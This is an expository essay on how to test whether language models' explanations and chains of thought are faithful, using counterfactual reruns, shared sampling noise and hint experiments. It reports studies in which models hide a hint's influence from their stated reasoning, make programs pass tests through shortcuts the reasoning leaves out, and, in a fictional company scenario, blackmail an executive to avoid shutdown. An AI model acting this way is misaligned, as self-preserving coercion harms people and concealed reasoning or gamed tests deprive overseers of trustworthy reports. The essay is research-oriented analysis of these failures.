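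A model's report about itself can be accurate even if it is only a good guess. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report a number from their own internals, such as how active a certain unit was when the model read a certain word. The reports were very accurate on new texts. But when the researchers replaced the number with a random one in the middle of a run, the reports for units in the later layers mostly did not reflect the change. The models had evidently learned to infer the number from other information that correlated with it, a failure that Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

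Nisbett and Wilson explained people's correct reports in much the same way, and their critics complained that no result could count against this explanation. With a model, the experimenter can change what the report is about, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the report changes too. After Tang and colleagues included such replacements in the training, the model's reports tracked both natural and replaced numbers. The skill did not carry over to units or layers the model had not been trained on, so it is still far from a general ability to explain decisions.

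### Was the stated reason false?

A group's average doesn't show whether a factor affected one person's answer. For a model with deterministic decoding, running it with and without the factor does show whether the factor affected its answer. Its explanation shows whether it left the factor out, although a passing mention can be hard to interpret. Even if the factor affected the answer and the model left it out, the reason the model gave can still be true. In the puzzle about the books, the green book is to the right of the red one, and the model may have relied on this as well as on the expert.

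The experimenters couldn't change which detergent a student's mother used, but anyone can move a book in a puzzle. Suppose we rewrite the prompt so that the green book is to the left of the red one, and run it with and without the expert:

| | Green to the right of red | Green to the left of red |
|---|---|---|
| With the expert's answer | Green | Green |
| Without the expert's answer | Blue | Red |

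In these results, the fact that the model cited was neither necessary nor sufficient for its answer. The model says "green" whenever the expert does, and only then, regardless of where the book is. If the upper right answer had been "red", both the cited fact and the expert's answer would have affected the model's answer, and the stated reason would have been true but incomplete.

Models can also propose such tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their decision about it would change. If the decision stays the same after the edit, the model was wrong about that case. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often. Prompting the models with a rationale led to smaller edits that looked more like a human's reasons but were less likely to change the decision, so the plausibility of an explanation did not show that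 it was correct.

Even the four runs don't rule out that the model's self-report is accurate. The expert's opinion may have led the model to look for something in favour of green, and it may have answered because of what it found. With the books rearranged, it might have found something else. Sandis made this kind of argument about the shopper who mistakenly thought that her stockings were smoother. To rule out this possibility here, researchers would have to find the activations that represent the green book's position and change them partway through the original run.

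Eftekharizadeh ran a comparable test of whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the expert's opinion without the explanation mentioning it. In one model, changing a pattern of activations that closely tracked the expert's choice had a clear effect on the explanation, and changing a random pattern of similar shape had less effect. But a pattern derived in the same way from scrambled data, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so the larger effect did not establish that the explanation used the expert's choice. A fourth model passed one such test, but the changes compared in that test differed in size.

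Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", because the cue could influence them through activations that nobody changed. An explanation that never mentions the expert may depend on the expert's opinion throughout or not at all, and it would read the same either way.

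## When does the same gap return for language models?

Most people use language models that sample their words at random, which makes a pair of runs much harder to interpret. If a model answers "green" with a hint and "blue" without it, the hint may have changed the answer, or the difference may be due to chance.

### A single random answer

Suppose a model answers either "green" or "blue", and the probability of "green" is 0.8 if the prompt contains a hint and 0.6 if it doesn't. For a one-word answer, an experimenter can read these probabilities directly from the model's final layer. A user sends the prompt with the hint and gets "green". Would she have got "green" without the hint?

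The limits on the probability of necessity apply to many runs of one prompt just as they do to many people. Here the lower limit is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25, and the upper limit is (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. The true value depends on how the program turns probabilities into a word. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1, and with the hint it says "green" if the number is below 0.8:

| What the program would do without the hint | Chance that this "green" needed the hint |
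|---|---|
| Keep the same number and say "green" if it is below 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Draw a new number and say "green" if it is below 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Keep the same number and say "green" if it is above 0.4 | 0.50 |

The first row is the usual way to share noise between two runs. It satisfies monotonicity, since removing the hint can turn "green" into "blue" but never the reverse. In the second row, the two runs are independent, so the run without the hint outputs "blue" 40% of the time regardless of the other run's output. The third row is contrived, because the program would have to read its number from the other end of the scale when the hint is removed. All three programs output "green" in 80% of runs with the hint and 60% without it, so these probabilities can't be used to tell which row applies.

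Oberst and Sontag (2019) explain in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that this problem affects any random process and that no data can test the monotonicity assumption. In a language model, however, the random step is software, so an engineer can look up how it works.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise, but then we can only see whether the hint changes the most probable answer. "Green" is more probable with or without the hint, so the model would say "green" both times. The hint would seem to have had no effect, even though it halved the chance of "blue".

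### Rerunning a model with the same random numbers

An experimenter can also choose the software. One option is the Gumbel-max method, which gives every possible token a score. The score is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution in the statistics of extreme values. The token with the highest score wins, and over many runs each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. To find out what one run would have produced without the hint, the experimenter removes the hint, keeps the random numbers and calculates the scores again:

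| | Green | Blue | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.50 | 1.50 | |
| Score with the hint | −0.22 + 0.50 = 0.28 | −1.61 + 1.50 = −0.11 | Green |
| Score without the hint | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 1.50 = 0.58 | Blue |

Without the hint, this run would not have answered "green". If the random numbers had been 1.00 for green and 0.30 for blue, the answer would have been "green" with or without the hint. Of all the runs that answer "green" with the hint, a quarter would give a different answer without it, as in the first row of the earlier table.

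Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this method on whole texts. Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and realises she has lost her crew and family for the sake of riches. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. When the model reused the original random numbers, the story stayed the same for more than a sentence, then changed course and ended with Maeve in the arms of a lost love, so in this run changing the captain's name changed the ending from sad to happy.

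To do this, the program has to record the state of its random number generator at every token. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, is not enough. A program that restarts in the middle of a text would use the first random numbers for tokens that originally used later ones.

If nobody recorded the random numbers, researchers can draw new ones that would have produced the observed words, using a method from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). Many sets of numbers would have produced those words, so the method gives a range of texts that the model might have written instead, and the experimenter can't tell which one it would have written.

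When there are more than two possible answers, even sensible-looking samplers can disagree. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be the options in a multiple-choice question:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the hint | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability without the hint | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the answer with the hint was B. If the sampler arranges the options from 0 to 1 in the order A, B, C, D, it must have drawn a number between 0.25 and 0.5. Without the hint, that range belongs to C, so the answer would have been C. If the order is A, B, D, C, the range belongs to D, so the answer would have been D. Under the Gumbel-max method, there is about a 77% chance that the answer would still have been B, and otherwise it would have been D. The hint was therefore certainly necessary under the first two samplers and probably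 unnecessary under the third, although the model and its probabilities are the same for all three.

Oberst and Sontag find the change from B to C unintuitive, because removing the hint makes C less likely and leaves B as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the answer can change from B to another option only if that option has become more likely relative to B. The Gumbel-max method meets this condition, but so do some other methods.

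Ravfogel and colleagues offer a further argument for using Gumbel noise. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled human choice by giving each option a fixed value plus independent random noise and assuming that people choose the option with the highest total. If language models choose words this way, only Gumbel noise fits their probabilities. But Ravfogel and colleagues admit that their case for Thurstone's model rests mainly on precedent. Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee of stability can fail under common settings that exclude improbable tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the method to student writing, uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles the original.

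Rerunning a model with the same noise reveals a fact about the model and sampler together. The model supplies the probabilities, and an engineer could replace the sampler without changing the model's parameters. If a company records its random numbers, a rerun can show whether a particular customer would have got a different answer from the whole system, which could matter a great deal to someone whose job application it rejected. But the model never receives the random numbers, only the words they lead to. It would be odd to call its explanation true under one sampler and false under another when the model had done exactly the same thing. The model determines the change in probability from 0.6 to 0.8. An experimenter can know that change exactly for a single prompt, which is far more than anyone knows about a student who says "Tide".

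### Reasoning that could have gone another way

A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and any of them can change the course of its reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that one sampled chain of reasoning is not enough to show what caused an answer. Instead, they go back to a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and see how the answers change.

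They used this method to study hints that a model does not mention. A version of DeepSeek's R1 answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a wrong hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without one. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

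The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the prompt no longer mentioned the professor. The increase was usually gradual and did not come from any single sentence. Models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider, and across the whole collection this word was 30% less common when the prompt included a hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint had biased a genuine reasoning process little by little. If so, the written reasons did help to produce the answer, and the hint influenced which reasons the model wrote. Sandis made a similar point about the shopper whose belief that one pair was smoother came from its position.

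*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also describes a failure in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the chain of thought stays almost the same. A user who sees only one chain can't tell whether the hint acted through the reasoning or bypassed it, but copying the chain into a prompt without the hint can help. If the model still tends to give the hinted answer, the hint acted at least partly through the chain.

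Macar and colleagues call their 40 chains unfaithful, but this is hard to establish for any single chain. If a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 50% to 60%, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is only one in six. With noise shared in the usual way, five in six chains that reached the hinted answer would have reached it without the professor. A chain that doesn't mention him may therefore have omitted nothing that affected its answer.

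Another of their experiments tests a reason found in models' own reasoning. In a fictional company, an AI system that handles email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues took 20 such chains of reasoning from each of four models and resampled 100 times from every sentence. At first, no type of sentence seemed to matter much more than any other, partly because the same idea often appeared again later. When they looked only at continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences about making a plan had a clear effect, while those about survival had almost none. The average effect of a sentence about survival was between 0.001 and 0.003, on a scale where a change from 0.8 to 0.6 would count as about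 0.1.

This is good evidence that statements about survival generally don't cause these models to blackmail. It is weaker evidence about one statement in one chain, because the published effects are averages over a type of sentence. Continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ from the others in other respects. And a model might act to preserve itself even if the sentence stating that motive has no effect on what it does. Macar and colleagues don't consider the result definitive either, since they examined only the text, not the activations.

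### Borrowing evidence from other questions

Running a model many times on one question gives a good estimate of how a factor affects its answers to that question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 runs, it chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30% of the time. The model's explanations often cited age, skills or character, but never gender.

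At least 59% of the runs that chose the 26-year-old woman would have gone the other way after the swap, since (0.74 − 0.30)/0.74 is 0.59, and the figure could be as high as 95%. Most of these explanations therefore left out something that made a difference. But up to 41% of them may have come from runs in which the younger candidate would have won regardless of gender, and we can't tell which ones from the wording.

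Running every version of every question a hundred times takes a lot of computation. In their main study, Matton and colleagues used 50 runs, which makes the estimates noisy, so they pooled information across questions. Another model, GPT-4o, listed the facts in each question and wrote versions that removed or changed one fact at a time. The researchers sorted the facts into categories, such as a person's identity or behaviour, and assumed that facts in the same category affect a model's answers by a similar amount. Their statistical model then adjusted the estimate for each question using the results from the others. If identity mattered a lot in most questions, the statistical model would move an unclear estimate of its effect in one question towards a large effect.

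This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it makes the estimate for one question depend partly on the average again. If identity didn't matter on a particular question, that question would look more typical than it was. Cash and Oppenheimer's estimates of parents' attribute weights had the same weakness.

Matton and colleagues scored faithfulness by correlating the effect of each fact with how often the explanations mentioned it. They tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent:

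| Model | Average score over the questions (90% interval) | Score on the bake-sale question (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.17 to 1.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | −0.34 (−0.92 to 0.28) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.45 (−0.18 to 1.00) |

The scores for the single question are very imprecise, partly because the question contained only three facts to correlate. GPT-4o's average score is respectable, but its explanations of its answer to this question may have been misleading about what affected that answer.

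The individual effects are more informative than the score. GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could determine who was incompetent, and explained that the men's actions were open to interpretation. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity alone therefore didn't reliably lead it to decline to choose. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught it to be careful when a question mentions social groups, a reason its explanations left out. Because GPT-4o nearly always gave the same answer when wealth was included, sampling noise is less of a concern here than in the nurse example.

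Even a score for one question is an average over 50 explanations, so a user who receives one of them still doesn't know whether it resembles the rest.

### What a faithfulness rate leaves open

Many studies report only one figure for a whole set of questions. The best known is probably *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, while others presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

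Some answers would have switched by chance, so the reasoning in those cases had no influence to acknowledge. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by counting how often answers moved to options that the hint had not suggested. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions with four options each, 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to the two remaining options, or 20 for each. Then about 20 of the 100 switches to the hinted option were probably chance, and the hint caused about 80. If 20 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate of acknowledgment is 20/80, or 25%, rather than 20%.

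Much like Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio, the corrected rate divides reported influences by estimated influences. Its advantage is that each question serves as its own comparison, so the researchers can leave out questions on which the model chose the hinted answer without the hint. But the correction assumes that accidental switches are equally likely to land on any of the other options. If the hinted option was already the model's second choice, more than 20 of the switches would be accidental. A strong hint could also attract answers that would otherwise have switched to the remaining options by chance, which would make the correction underestimate how often chance changes an answer. As with the students, the calculation doesn't show which 80 answers the hint changed, or whether they include the 20 whose chains mention it.

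A rate of 25% doesn't mean that a given explanation has a 25% chance of being true. If the explanation mentions the hint, the reader can already see that it didn't leave the hint out. If it doesn't mention the hint, the hint may have made no difference, and even if the hint did, the reasons in the explanation may have mattered too.

The rate also depends on which cases the researchers group together. For the hints about unauthorised access, Chen and colleagues found 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, which reverses the order of the two models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a model's faithfulness also varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

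Rates are most useful for comparing ways of training a model. Suppose a company worries that its model takes shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what it should. The model omits 10% of its shortcuts from its written reasoning after one kind of training and 35% after another. With enough tasks, this would be strong evidence that the second kind of training makes the reasoning less complete than the first does.

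Someone reading a single chain that mentions no shortcut needs a different number, the chance that this chain conceals one. That also depends on how often the model takes shortcuts at all. Here are the results for two invented frequencies:

| Tasks on which the model takes a shortcut | Chance that a silent chain conceals one, after the first training | After the second training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
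| 50% | 9% | 26% |

In every case, most of the silent chains leave nothing out. The second training roughly triples the risk that a silent chain is misleading, but the rates don't show which ones are. The rate is enough for a company choosing between two ways of training a model, but a user deciding whether to trust one piece of reasoning also needs evidence about that piece.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that existing tests generally judge a model or a whole response, not what particular steps of the reasoning contribute. *Position* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to testing a single explanation. Researchers identify the factors cited as decisive in a chain of thought, change them in the prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the chain implies. Unlike a planted hint, this tests the reason the model gave. If the model's answers vary randomly,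 the experimenter would still have to run both versions many times, and would learn how much the factor mattered for this prompt, but not whether it decided this particular run.

### Edits that change too much

All these tests assume that the experimenter changed only one thing, which is easy to get wrong. If the experimenter deletes a medical degree from a CV but leaves in ten years of work as a surgeon, the model can infer the degree, and the deletion will seem to make no difference. Matton and colleagues concede that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated in this way, and suggest changing several at once. They also found occasional errors in GPT-4o's edits.

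Edits to a model's reasoning can have little effect because they are unlike what the model would write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into chains of thought that had led to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect, and the model often ignored them or quickly moved on. The researchers then had the model itself write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Someone who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that ethical doubts in the reasoning make no difference.

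Editing one fact inside a model can also change others. Ravfogel and colleagues examined a published method for editing a single fact. The edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in the small model GPT2-XL. They regenerated the original model's sentences about the museum with the edited model, using the same random noise so that chance could not account for the differences. Only 54.6% of the new sentences placed the Louvre in Rome, and other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a Pope Hadrian. The edit also altered 10% to 15% of the text in continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, even though the method was the most precise of those they tested.

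The best way to address this problem is to make several different edits to the prompt. For example, an experimenter can remove the expert or have him recommend another answer. Each edit may have side effects, but different edits are unlikely to have the same ones, so if they all change the answer in the expected direction, the expert's opinion is probably responsible. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning shows how much the wording alone matters.

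Researchers face a related problem when they look for the part of a network that carries some piece of information, because they often find it by averaging over many texts. For one test, Ravfogel and colleagues used 15,000 pairs of biographies of men and women to find a change in activations that makes the average text about a man resemble the average text about a woman. Such a change may capture gender well in general but miss how the model represents it in one unusual biography.

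A component's average effect can also differ from its effect on a single answer. If switching off a component changes the answer to 10 of 100 prompts, its average effect is ten percentage points, but it made no difference to the other 90 answers. An explanation of one of those 90 can be true even if it doesn't reflect what the component does. In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues found that remarks about a candidate being overqualified tended to lead a model to reject the CV. But they resampled only once from each sentence and averaged over many chains, so the result doesn't show whether the remark mattered in a particular rejection. They would have needed to resample that chain many times to show this, as they did in the blackmail experiment.

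For a component, the equivalent check is to switch it off while the model answers the same prompt. With deterministic decoding, this takes one extra run. A changed answer shows that the component mattered in this case, unless switching it off damaged something else. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because another part of the network may have taken over its role, much as the disease would have killed the patient anyway in the morphine example.

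Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the written reasoning with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. The two kinds are related, but training a model to do better on one does not reliably improve its results on the other. An explanation may therefore pass one test only because developers trained the model for that test.
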